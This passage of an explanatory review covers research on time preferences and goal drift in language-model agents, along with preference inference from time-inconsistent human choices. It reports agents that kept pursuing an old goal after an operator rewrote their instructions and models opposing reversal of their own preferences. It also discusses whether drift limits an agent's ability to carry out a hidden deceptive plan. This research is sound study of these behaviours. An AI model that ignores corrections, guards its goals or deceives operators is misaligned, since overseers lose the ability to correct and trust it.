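The most closely studied model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the undeliverable sum 47% to 53% of the time. It mostly picked whichever option came first, rather than weighing the two and finding them close. When the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same sum in at most 6% of cases. The original Qwen3-4B did worse, choosing the deliverable sum only 24% of the time. Choosing the undeliverable sum is a failure of competence, not impatience, since even a very patient agent has no use for money that comes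 too late.

However, the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes as it processes text) did encode the deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found time horizons arranged there in order from seconds to centuries, but this information had little influence on the model's choice. They also changed the preference directly by adding a fixed pattern to the activity at one layer of the network, which multiplied the model's odds of favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4.

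Leading companies' models did far better. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the deliverable sum every time, and several others did so at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to do this by following a crude rule of taking the earlier payment whenever the deadline was less than ten years away. The rule failed at longer horizons.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored perfectly on deadlines, but when there was no deadline, its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. It took the ten-year option 94% of the time when that option was listed second and 17% when it was listed first. Its 55% average therefore mostly reflects a habit of choosing the second option rather than a mild preference for waiting. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 did favour waiting. GPT-5.4 took the ten-year option 92% of the time when it was listed second and 83% when it was first,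 and Opus 4.7 took it 96% and 92% of the time. These models, too, have newer successors.

### Whether choices about money reveal what governs action

A language model has no obvious use for money. When it chooses between payments for a user, it may be giving sensible financial advice, and for anyone who can borrow and lend, the sensible choice depends on the market interest rate, not on their own patience. Most of the rates that Fish and colleagues measured are in the range that banks charge or pay, so they may reflect what the models have learned about finance. A single sentence in the prompt also overrides them.

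An agent that is impatient at work might skip tests to finish sooner, or abandon a project whose benefits come late. Asking a model whether it prefers $100 now to $105 later doesn't measure this kind of impatience, and a model could be patient about money but careless about finishing its work properly.

There is some evidence that stated preferences carry over to other behaviour. The researchers who offered models $1,000 also estimated how much each model valued many other outcomes, by asking it to compare them in pairs. They then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire. Over 60% of the time, the largest models named the option they had valued most, but these were still answers to hypothetical questions. Fish and colleagues ran another test, which made models trade efficiency against equal pay, and its results were consistent with other researchers'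 measurements of the models' political leanings. They left open whether models would show the same interest rates outside their own test.

The money experiments are therefore useful evidence about the advice a model will give on saving and spending, but weak evidence about whether an agent built on that model would delay resisting a shutdown or give up a long-term plan. Observing agents as they carry out tasks is a better way to study those behaviors.

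### The stock-trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, gave each agent a single goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, which represented three months, the agent received new prices, looked up information and bought or sold stocks. Each stock served one goal or the other, so the researchers could measure drift from what the agent bought, without relying on what it said about itself.

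In one 30-step version, the agent also received emails and news articles that pushed it towards the other goal. An agent told to cut emissions might hear from an investor who was unhappy with the fund's returns, though no message directly told it to change its goal. The drift score measures how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2.

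All four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted. When the system prompt only stated the goal, drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal. More capable models didn't always drift less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had the highest scores with the profit goal, both above 0.9. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that the stated goal was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

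The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which developers train models to care about. An agent that gave in to them may have been following values it already had, or making a reasonable guess about what the fund's investors wanted. In either case, its preferences need not have changed. The model itself stays the same throughout a run, and only its input grows. Goal drift in this sense is a change in behaviour, with or without preference drift.

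Another version tested whether an agent would start treating a means to its goal as the goal itself. The agent's real goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that the fund had reached that size and return to its original goal. The longest profit phase took 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and some full runs exceeded 100,000 tokens.

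GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, and in the hardest conditions it only occasionally failed to sell some of the old ones. Agents generally drifted more by failing to sell than by buying. An agent may therefore make new decisions that serve its proper goal without undoing what it did while pursuing another.

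### Why agents drift

Arike and colleagues considered three possible causes of goal drift. The first was that an agent might lose track of instructions given much earlier. To test this, they replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most agents then drifted much less, so length alone was not the main cause.

The second was imitation. A language model tends to continue patterns in its text, so after many steps of buying for profit, the easiest continuation is to buy for profit again. The researchers replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings and left the other messages in place. Agents with more of these random replies did worse afterwards, and the decline was largest in the models most prone to drift. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers called the evidence only suggestive.

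The last possibility was that some models are better at reminding themselves of the goal. GPT-4o mini drifted less than usual when it continued a history that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. When Claude took over from GPT-4o mini, it bought some of the wrong stocks, which it had never done when continuing its own work. Again, most of the differences were not statistically significant.

Arike and colleagues advised against using their simulation to compare later models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models they tested are now long out of date.

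### Drift passed from one agent to another

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and kept GPT-4o mini for comparison. They tested Claude and Gemini with and without a reasoning step before each reply. GPT-4o mini drifted under 30 steps of pressure to abandon the profit goal, but the newer models showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations.

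The researchers then had each newer model take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. The system prompt still gave the original goal, but the history showed an agent pursuing the other goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini without reasoning followed the history and usually drifted further. Claude and Gemini with reasoning generally recognised the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal before the switch, only GPT-5.1 always returned to zero drift within ten steps. The others mostly invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, as the earlier models had.

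Some of this drift came from ambiguous instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the agent had to use its whole budget for the goal, including the stocks it already held. Menon and colleagues also tested how well models obeyed the system prompt when a user message openly contradicted it, but the results did not predict which models would drift. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on that test but was one of the models most likely to inherit drift.

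The effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency department, agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most newer models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. A low drift score here meant that the agent kept putting insured patients ahead of sicker uninsured ones, so drifting from an instruction does not always make an agent's behaviour worse.

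### When the operator changes the goal

In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, the agent was supposed to change its goal. After it had pursued profits for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions instead, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did so when it could reason first. Without reasoning, Claude consistently kept pursuing profits, and so did Qwen3-235B.

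An operator would see an agent ignoring a correction. Habit or a failure to notice the edit seems a likelier explanation, since nothing in the test suggests that the agent was protecting its old goal for the reasons Omohundro gave. The practical problem is similar, though, because the agent keeps doing what its operator no longer wants.

The researchers who ran the $1,000 experiment also had models compare possible futures, including some in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models' answers were more opposed to these reversals, especially where the original preference was strong. The researchers noted that this does not show models resisting such changes in practice. The result fits the argument that capable agents will want to keep their goals, but it comes from answers about imaginary futures, and the models are now old.

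### Long tasks in late 2026

More recent agents seem to keep to their goals well in ordinary work. The benchmark *3D GameDev Arena* (November 2026) has agents plan, build and test large browser games. Agents were working on the user's request 96% to 100% of the time over full runs, and at least 94% of the time on the largest tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% throughout. One model, Kimi K3, slipped on the largest tasks, but it did so in the first quarter of the run rather than at the end, which is evidence against the idea that agents gradually forget what they are doing.

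The benchmark also measured how closely agents followed their first plan. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its first plan 100% of the time at first but 91.4% of the time in the last quarter, while its score for keeping to the goal stayed at 100%. Nearly all of the extra work still served the goal, and typically it had been approved after the agent wrote the plan, so the agent was responding to new information. Counting every departure from the first plan as drift would have misclassified these responses.

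These results cannot replace the stock-trading ones, because building a game presumably gives an agent less reason to abandon its goal than a series of emails asking it to, and the newest models tested for pressure and inherited drift are GPT-5.1 and others of about the same age. Researchers still treat drift as an open problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) describes it as hard to detect during a task because it builds up gradually from actions that each look reasonable. The paper trains a second agent to watch for drift and correct it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (August 2026) found that testers still had no general criterion for goal drift, and that the proposed measures were early and not standardised.

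### Whether errors follow a pattern

An agent can also fail without moving towards any particular goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' errors are more like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or more like accidents. They ran models on the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

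For example, suppose an agent's code passes a test with probability p. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the agent's average squared error is 1 − p. Bias contributes (1 − p)² of this and variance contributes p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. It is 0 for an agent that always fails the test, 0.5 for one that fails half the time, and 0.9 for one that fails one time in ten. A high error-incoherence means the failures are irregular, and there may be very few of them.

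Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the less consistent its errors were. This might have been because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked one question about being disconnected.

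The effect of model size was mixed. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose as models got larger, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

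Averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged. This works for answering questions, but an agent cannot average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also made their errors slightly more coherent, except for Claude Sonnet 4.

Error-incoherence is measured across separate attempts at a task, while time inconsistency is a change in an agent's ranking of its options within a single attempt. An agent that picked a goal at random at the start of each attempt and then pursued it steadily would score as very incoherent, but it could still do a great deal of harm in one attempt.

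The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, capable models will learn to pursue it consistently, and bias will dominate. Their results therefore reduce the concern that a model will steadily pursue a wrong goal it picked up by accident, but give much less reassurance about one that training rewarded. Newer models have replaced all the ones they tested.

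### Drift as a safeguard and as a hazard

Menon and colleagues point out that goal drift currently limits deception. To mislead its operators for weeks, an agent has to keep its story consistent and its goal fixed, and an agent that drifts may do neither. They add that agents that resist drift may also be harder to correct. But an agent that drifts may do things nobody intended. Hägele and colleagues expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like a machine carrying out a plan.

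Both views can be right about the same agent. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of straying permanently from its current aim. Over 100 steps, it has a 37% chance of completing a hidden plan and a 63% chance of straying from an honest task. If the chance of straying at each step falls to 0.1%, those figures become 90% and 10%. The improvement that makes the agent more reliable at its assigned work would also make it more reliable at deception, if it had a reason to deceive.

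This makes drift a poor safeguard. Developers have strong reasons to remove it, since customers want agents that finish long tasks, and the results from late 2026 suggest that they have largely done so for ordinary work. Harmful plans can also be short. An agent that needs only five steps to do something irreversible will complete them 95% of the time even at the 1% rate. Drift could still interrupt longer schemes, and a failed attempt might alert the operators, but drift would also keep causing accidents.

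These experiments lend less support to the worry that steady agents will be harder to correct. GPT-5.1 held its goal under pressure, recovered after taking over from an agent that had drifted, and switched goals immediately when the operator rewrote its instructions. Qwen3-235B was more likely to inherit drift and worse at adopting the new goal. An agent can apparently resist pressure from other people and still respond to its operator. But the goals in these tests came from the operator's prompt, so the results give little indication of how an agent would treat a goal it had acquired in training.

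## Inferring preferences from time-inconsistent choices

In those tests an operator wrote down the agent's goal, but an assistant often has to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a reward function that would explain the behaviour, given an assumption about how the person chooses. The usual assumption is that people pick the best option available, apart from random mistakes.

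Unlike random mistakes, present bias does not cancel out over many choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A program that assumes mistakes are random could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value. If they smoke on 28 days out of 30, the program will infer that they prefer smoking to not smoking, and another month of the same behaviour will strengthen that inference.

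### A model with the bias built in

Evans and colleagues instead put the bias into the assumption about how people choose. They start from the softmax rule, which many other programs of this kind also use:

P(a) ∝ e^(α·EU(a))

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing action a, EU(a) is its expected utility, and α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one of two options is worth 3 more than the other, the person picks the better one 95% of the time when α is 1 and 57% of the time when α is 0.1. At α = 0 they choose at random.

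They then make expected utility depend on a delay d, the number of steps ahead that the person is imagining:

EU_d(a) = U(a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU_{d+1}(a′)]

The first term is the hyperbolically discounted utility of the action itself. The second is the expected value of everything that follows, starting with the next action a′. When the person acts, d is 0.

To calculate the second term, the agent has to predict its own next action. Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they make this prediction. A naive agent uses a delay of d + 1, as if its later self will keep discounting from today's standpoint, while a sophisticated agent uses a delay of 0, because its later self will use that delay.

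The program isn't told in advance what kind of person it is observing, so it evaluates many combinations of the person's utilities, beliefs about the world, discount rate k, reliability α, and discounting type (naive, sophisticated or none). Evans and colleagues make every value within a fixed range equally likely at the start. The program then calculates how probable the observed actions are under each combination, and raises or lowers the probability of that combination accordingly.

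### Two routes to lunch

The main example is a small neighbourhood with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Each place gives one utility on arrival and another a time step later, so a meal can be tempting at first and disappointing afterwards.

Suppose a donut is worth 12 on arrival and −6 a step later, while the cafe is worth nothing on arrival and 24 a step later. One donut shop is two steps from the start. The other is three steps away, on the direct route to the cafe, which is two steps further on. A detour avoids both donut shops but adds two steps. With k = 1, the options have these values:

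| Option | Value at the start | Value at the second donut shop's door |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 2.5 | |
| Second donut shop | 1.8 | 9 |
| Cafe by the direct route | 3.4 | 6 |
| Cafe by the detour | 2.7 | |

Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe by the direct route but goes into the second donut shop when she reaches it. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees that she would do the same, so she takes the detour.

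Someone who only wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer shop, so Alice's route is a mistake whether she prefers donuts or the cafe. The program therefore infers that she either chooses almost at random or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut shop, but not by enough to resist the donuts. With the numbers above, the cafe's later benefit must be between 17.5 and 36. Beth's detour implies a benefit between 22.5 and 36, because above 36 she could have walked safely past the donut shop.

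The program must consider more explanations if it doesn't know what the person believes. For example, Alice may not have known that the nearer donut shop was open. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have been heading there because she thought it was open.

In another example, the same person chooses lunch three times. They eat at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, after a detour like Beth's. From these choices, the program infers a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the cafe. A version that doesn't model time inconsistency infers that they prefer donuts and treats the trip to the cafe as a random mistake. The 0.59 is only slightly better than even, as it should be after three lunches, and it rises if the program starts with a lower probability of very random behaviour.

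### Comparing the program with human judges

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences by asking people to explain the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 people were told that Alice or Beth knew the neighbourhood, and saw two of her earlier trips, which suggested that she preferred the cafe. They then rated several explanations of her route. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or liking a long walk.

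In the second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier trips or learning what the person knew. The program's three highest-scoring explanations were also the three that people gave most often. Both the program and the people ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences, such as liking one donut shop more than the other, above time inconsistency. The program ranked time inconsistency lower because it produces these routes only within a narrow range of utilities, as in the example above.

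In the third, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly divided. Even an even split would be notable, given that the person chose donuts twice as often as the cafe.

These experiments show that the program infers preferences roughly as human observers do, but not that its conclusions are right, since observers also have to guess what other people want. Evans and colleagues say that researchers need a better standard for judging such programs and more realistic tests than navigating a grid.

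### When a known bias helps

A biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one if the observer knows the bias. On Monday, Miller and Yampolskiy's agent prefers to wait for 30, but on Tuesday it takes 16. An observer who knows that its k is 1 and sees both rankings can infer that it values the larger reward at between 1.5 and 2 times the smaller. An exponential discounter with γ = ½ would prefer the smaller reward on both days, so the observer would learn only that the ratio is below 2.

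*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this idea with simulated people. In one test, a driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much they valued speed. The driver planned a fixed number of steps ahead and then replanned, as a naive agent with a sliding horizon does. A driver who looked seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four reward functions. Drivers who looked only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

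After processing the driver's choices, the program typically gave the true reward function a probability of 50% when the horizon was three steps, 44% when it was five, and 25% when it was seven. The last figure is no better than guessing among the four reward functions.

Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of bias in small random environments. At the right strength, seven of them, including a form of hyperbolic discounting, made the reward function easier to infer than perfect rationality did. Many made it harder at other strengths, especially extreme ones.

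When Chan and colleagues' program wrongly treated a simulated person's biased choices as random mistakes, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the choices and kept its initial guess. In many cases it did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon. But the researchers gave each simulated person only one bias. Real people have several at once, and nobody can look up their true reward function to check the program's conclusions.

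### What unlimited behaviour leaves open

Even a program with a perfect model of a person's bias may not learn enough to help them. Suppose it knows their discount function and way of planning exactly, and has seen them make every choice any number of times. It can still move reward from one step to the next in its estimate of what they value without changing the choices it predicts, so it can't tell from their choices alone which estimate is right.

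In Skalse and Abate's gym example, the agent gives a reward one step away half the weight of an immediate one. Suppose buying the membership added 20 to the agent's reward, and its next action, whatever it was, subtracted 40. When the agent decides whether to buy, it counts the later 40 as 20, so the two changes cancel out. Once it has bought the membership, it loses the same 40 whether it exercises or goes home, so the loss doesn't affect that choice either.

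| Step | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | −1 | 19 |
| Exercise | −16 | −56 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −40 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Go home without buying | 0 | 0 |

Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents would each behave the same way under both reward functions, so no amount of watching them would reveal which function is right.

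The choice between the two reward functions matters if an assistant plans for the agent with a different discount function, perhaps to avoid copying the agent's impatience. With exponential discounting and γ = 0.9, joining the gym and exercising is worth 8.9 under the first reward function, so the assistant should sign the agent up. Under the second it is worth −7.1, so the assistant should keep the agent away from the gym.

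Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is almost universal. They consider naive, sophisticated and resolute agents that choose by the softmax rule, in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. For naive and sophisticated agents, they show that two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if, in each situation, switching from one to the other changes the value the agent calculates for every available action by the same amount.

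Skalse and Abate's main theorem covers all three kinds of agent and any task in which some action affects the chance of reaching some later situation before the end. For every reward function, there is another that produces identical behaviour under the agent's discount function d but has a different best policy under exponential discounting with factor γ. This holds unless d(1) = γ, meaning that both discount functions give the same weight to a reward one step away. In the gym example, γ would have to be ½, which discounts a reward one step away as steeply as the agent does. Even when d(1) = γ, they prove that the same problem arises in some environments if the two functions differ at some longer delay that the task can involve.

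The theorem is about planning with a different discount function from the one the person used, even if the person is time-consistent. For example, the behaviour of an exponential discounter with γ = 0.8 doesn't determine what would be best with γ = 0.9. But time-inconsistent people are always affected, because an assistant that plans consistently for them has to use a discount function that isn't theirs.

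The second reward function in the table is strange because going home lowers the reward by 40 after buying a membership but has no effect on it otherwise. A program could rule this function out by assuming that going home is worth the same in both cases. That assumption seems reasonable, but it has to be built into the program because the agent's behaviour doesn't support it over the alternative. Observing the same person in several environments may also help. Skalse and Abate cite work that reduced the ambiguity this way for exponential discounters.

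### Estimating the discount function

Economists face a harder version of the problem, because they usually have to estimate the discount function as well as the utilities. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that economists cannot infer an exponential discounter's γ from choices alone. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) extends the result to present bias. For any values of β and δ, some utility function will fit the choices perfectly.

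For example, suppose someone does an optional task 73% of the time. Under the softmax rule with α = 1, doing it is worth 1 more to them than skipping it. Suppose doing it also makes the next period better by 10. If they give the next period a weight of 0.9, the task's own utility is 1 − 9 = −8. If the weight is 0.5, it is 1 − 5 = −4. So a patient person who hates the task and an impatient person who only dislikes it would do it equally often.

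To tell them apart, economists use exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that something affects the future without affecting utility now. Suppose that in a second situation the task is just as unpleasant but makes the next period better by 14 instead of 10. If the person now does it 95% of the time, doing it is worth 3 more than skipping it. The extra 4 in the next period has therefore added 2 to the task's value, so the weight must be a half. This inference depends on the assumption that the task is equally unpleasant in both situations.

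This weight is the product βδ, which doesn't show how much of the person's impatience is present bias. Separating β from δ takes at least three periods, since present bias appears only when an earlier self and a later self disagree about a trade-off. Abbring and colleagues prove that two exclusion restrictions usually leave a limited number of possible pairs (β, δ). In a three-period example, only one pair remains. In a ten-period model with one restriction on each of the first two periods, the theorem allows up to 72 pairs. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found a similar difficulty with exponential discounting, where one restriction leaves a finite set of possible discount factors that may contain more than one.

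Even when only one pair of β and δ fits in theory, real data may not be good enough to find it. Abbring and colleagues report that economists can estimate the product βδ precisely but β and δ separately only poorly, because the two play nearly interchangeable roles in the equations. An agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 has the same βδ as one with β = 0.99 and δ = 0.7, but the first gives a reward 20 periods away a weight of 0.57, and the second gives it less than 0.001. This difference can matter a lot because, as the savings examples showed, an agent's weight on distant dates largely determines how much it accumulates.

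These results also assume that people are sophisticated. In 2015 Fang and Wang published a model of women's decisions about mammograms that allowed for partial naivety, with a proof that exclusion restrictions could identify present bias in it. Abbring and Daljord later showed that the main proof was wrong. Abbring and colleagues think the model can possibly still be identified, but their own method does not extend easily to naive people. They cite a proof by other economists that covers partly naive people in a three-period model of demand for insecticide-treated nets, under particular restrictions.

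*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) instead uses changes in people's choices as a deadline approaches. For sophisticated agents, these changes identify β, δ and the utility function exactly. The method presumably requires the utility function to stay the same from period to period, because if it could vary freely, a change in utility could explain any change in behaviour.

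### Delay and reversals without present bias

People may put a task off until the deadline because of present bias, but a patient person may also wait in case tomorrow is more convenient. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) study people who must do a task by a deadline, when the inconvenience of doing it varies randomly from day to day. The chance that such a person does the task, if they haven't yet, rises as the deadline approaches. Heidhues and Strack prove that any such rising pattern fits any values of the present-bias parameter β and the discount factor δ, given a suitable distribution of inconvenience, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive.

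In one example, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias, the other has β = 0.8, and their costs follow slightly different distributions. Their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than half a percentage point.

Economists often deal with this by assuming a particular shape for the distribution. Heidhues and Strack show the risk by simulating a person with no present bias, whose payoffs from doing the task are uniformly distributed. An economist who knew the average and spread of the payoffs but assumed the wrong shape would estimate a β of about 0.82 with a normal distribution, 0.76 with a logistic one and 0.56 with an extreme value distribution. Adding extreme value noise to every option also produces the softmax rule, so programs like that of Evans and colleagues may be sensitive to the same assumption.

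Economists could learn something about β without assuming a shape for the distribution of payoffs if they also knew what a sophisticated person would pay each day to keep the option of waiting. In Heidhues and Strack's example, five days of such data were almost useless. Twenty days gave a precise estimate of β, but only when the economist already knew δ.

A change of plan doesn't prove that someone's preferences are inconsistent, though it may seem to be stronger evidence than delay. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20% did when they could choose again on the day. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that people with consistent preferences could also switch in this way.

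Suppose a person orders a snack a week ahead. There is a 20% chance that on the day they will have overeaten and will prefer the healthy snack by a margin of 5. Otherwise they will prefer the unhealthy one by a margin of 1. When they order, the expected value of the unhealthy snack relative to the healthy one is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so they choose the healthy snack. On the day, 80% of such people want to switch because they have learned how hungry they are. Their earlier choice was a sensible precaution against having overeaten.

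Strack and Taubinsky prove that this kind of explanation is almost always available. They consider options on a single scale, where each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. If economists know the full earlier ranking, they can rule out consistent preferences only when people prefer one option in advance and are then certain to prefer the other, which experiments rarely find.

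The same uncertainty affects estimates of how biased people are. Strack and Taubinsky describe an imaginary worker who plans to divide a job equally between two days, but on the first day does an average of 45% of it. These figures are consistent with a β anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on how quickly effort becomes unpleasant and what the worker learns on the first day. A β above 1 means a bias towards the future. The standard assumptions give 0.82 or 0.67, but the data don't support those assumptions over the others.

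Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead at whether people will pay to restrict their own future choices. This is better evidence in one respect, because someone who is merely unsure what they will want has a reason to keep their options open, as in Kreps's model, but no reason to pay to close them. However, people who are naive about their own inconsistency won't pay either, so a refusal reveals little. Strack and Taubinsky also find that combining data on commitment contracts with data on changes of plan does not solve the identification problem.

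They do describe conditions under which economists can measure the bias. The main one is that people don't learn more between the two decisions about the value of what they're choosing, as with money they will receive far in the future. They think several recent experiments plausibly meet these conditions. An assistant that only watches someone's everyday choices usually can't arrange such conditions.

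### Separating values from biases

All these methods assume that the person belongs to some limited family of planners. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a program could learn from behaviour alone, without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour.

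Without assumptions about how a person plans, any reward function can fit any behaviour, because some planner would always turn the one into the other. Someone who buys a gym membership and then goes home may want to be fit but be naive about their present bias. They may want nothing at all and act out of habit. They may have wanted to do exactly what they did at each step and planned perfectly. Or they may hate everything they did and always choose the action that least satisfies their preferences.

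When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward function and the planner, and find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help here. The last three explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, because a program can construct each of them from the behaviour in a few extra steps. The explanation most people would find reasonable takes much more information, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

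The first part of the argument, that behaviour fits any reward function, is beyond dispute. The part about reasonable explanations is informal. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture, and it depends on which programming languages count as reasonable. They conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

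Evans and colleagues make an assumption of this kind when they treat hyperbolic discounting as part of how people plan, not part of what they want. Their program can then infer that the smoker would rather quit. A program that treated a strong wish for immediate pleasure as one of the smoker's values would predict the same behaviour but recommend cigarettes. Data about smoking can't determine which program to use, because that depends on which of the smoker's preferences should count.

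This obstacle is weaker in practice than in theory, because people also say what they want, explain their regrets and ask for help with their bad habits. A program still has to assume something about how those statements relate to their values, but "people who say they want to quit usually mean it" is much easier to defend than a complete theory of human planning.

### What comparison-based training assumes about time

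Developers of language models often learn what people want by asking them to compare responses. A rater sees two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, a program that gives each response a score r, so that its scores match the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is the softmax rule with two options and α = 1. Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they commonly use the same formula.

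The formula includes neither the date of the comparison nor the delay before a response has its effects. It therefore assumes that a rater would rank two responses the same way whenever someone asked, apart from random error. In an early version, which Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, raters compared short clips of simulated robots, and the formula added up the rewards in each clip without discounting. This assumes that raters don't care when things happen within a clip.

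These assumptions may be harmless when raters are checking whether an answer is correct. They matter more when the better response depends on when the user is asked. Suppose a student is choosing between a tutor that explains each step and one that just gives the answer. A week before the deadline, the student prefers the explanation 80% of the time. On the last night, they prefer the answer 80% of the time. If half the comparisons come from each occasion, each tutor wins half the time and the two get equal scores. The reward model therefore learns that the student is indifferent, even though they have a strong preference on both occasions.

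If all the comparisons came from the last night, the reward model would learn to score giving the student the answer highly. Raters usually choose soon after reading the responses, so their choices probably reflect immediate appeal better than later regret. Developers could record when each rater answered and ask again a week later. If the answers differed, a single score would not be enough. But as with the snacks, developers could not tell from the two answers alone whether the rater had given in to temptation the first time or had learned something since.

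## Whose preferences an assistant should serve when they change

Even if an assistant knows what a person wants at each time, it still has to choose which preferences to serve when the earlier and later ones conflict. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food.

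Derek Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), with a wife in the assistant's place. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years, and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks her to consent. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit suggested that she might feel bound to the young man as if he were a different person, one her husband cannot speak for.

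### Five answers

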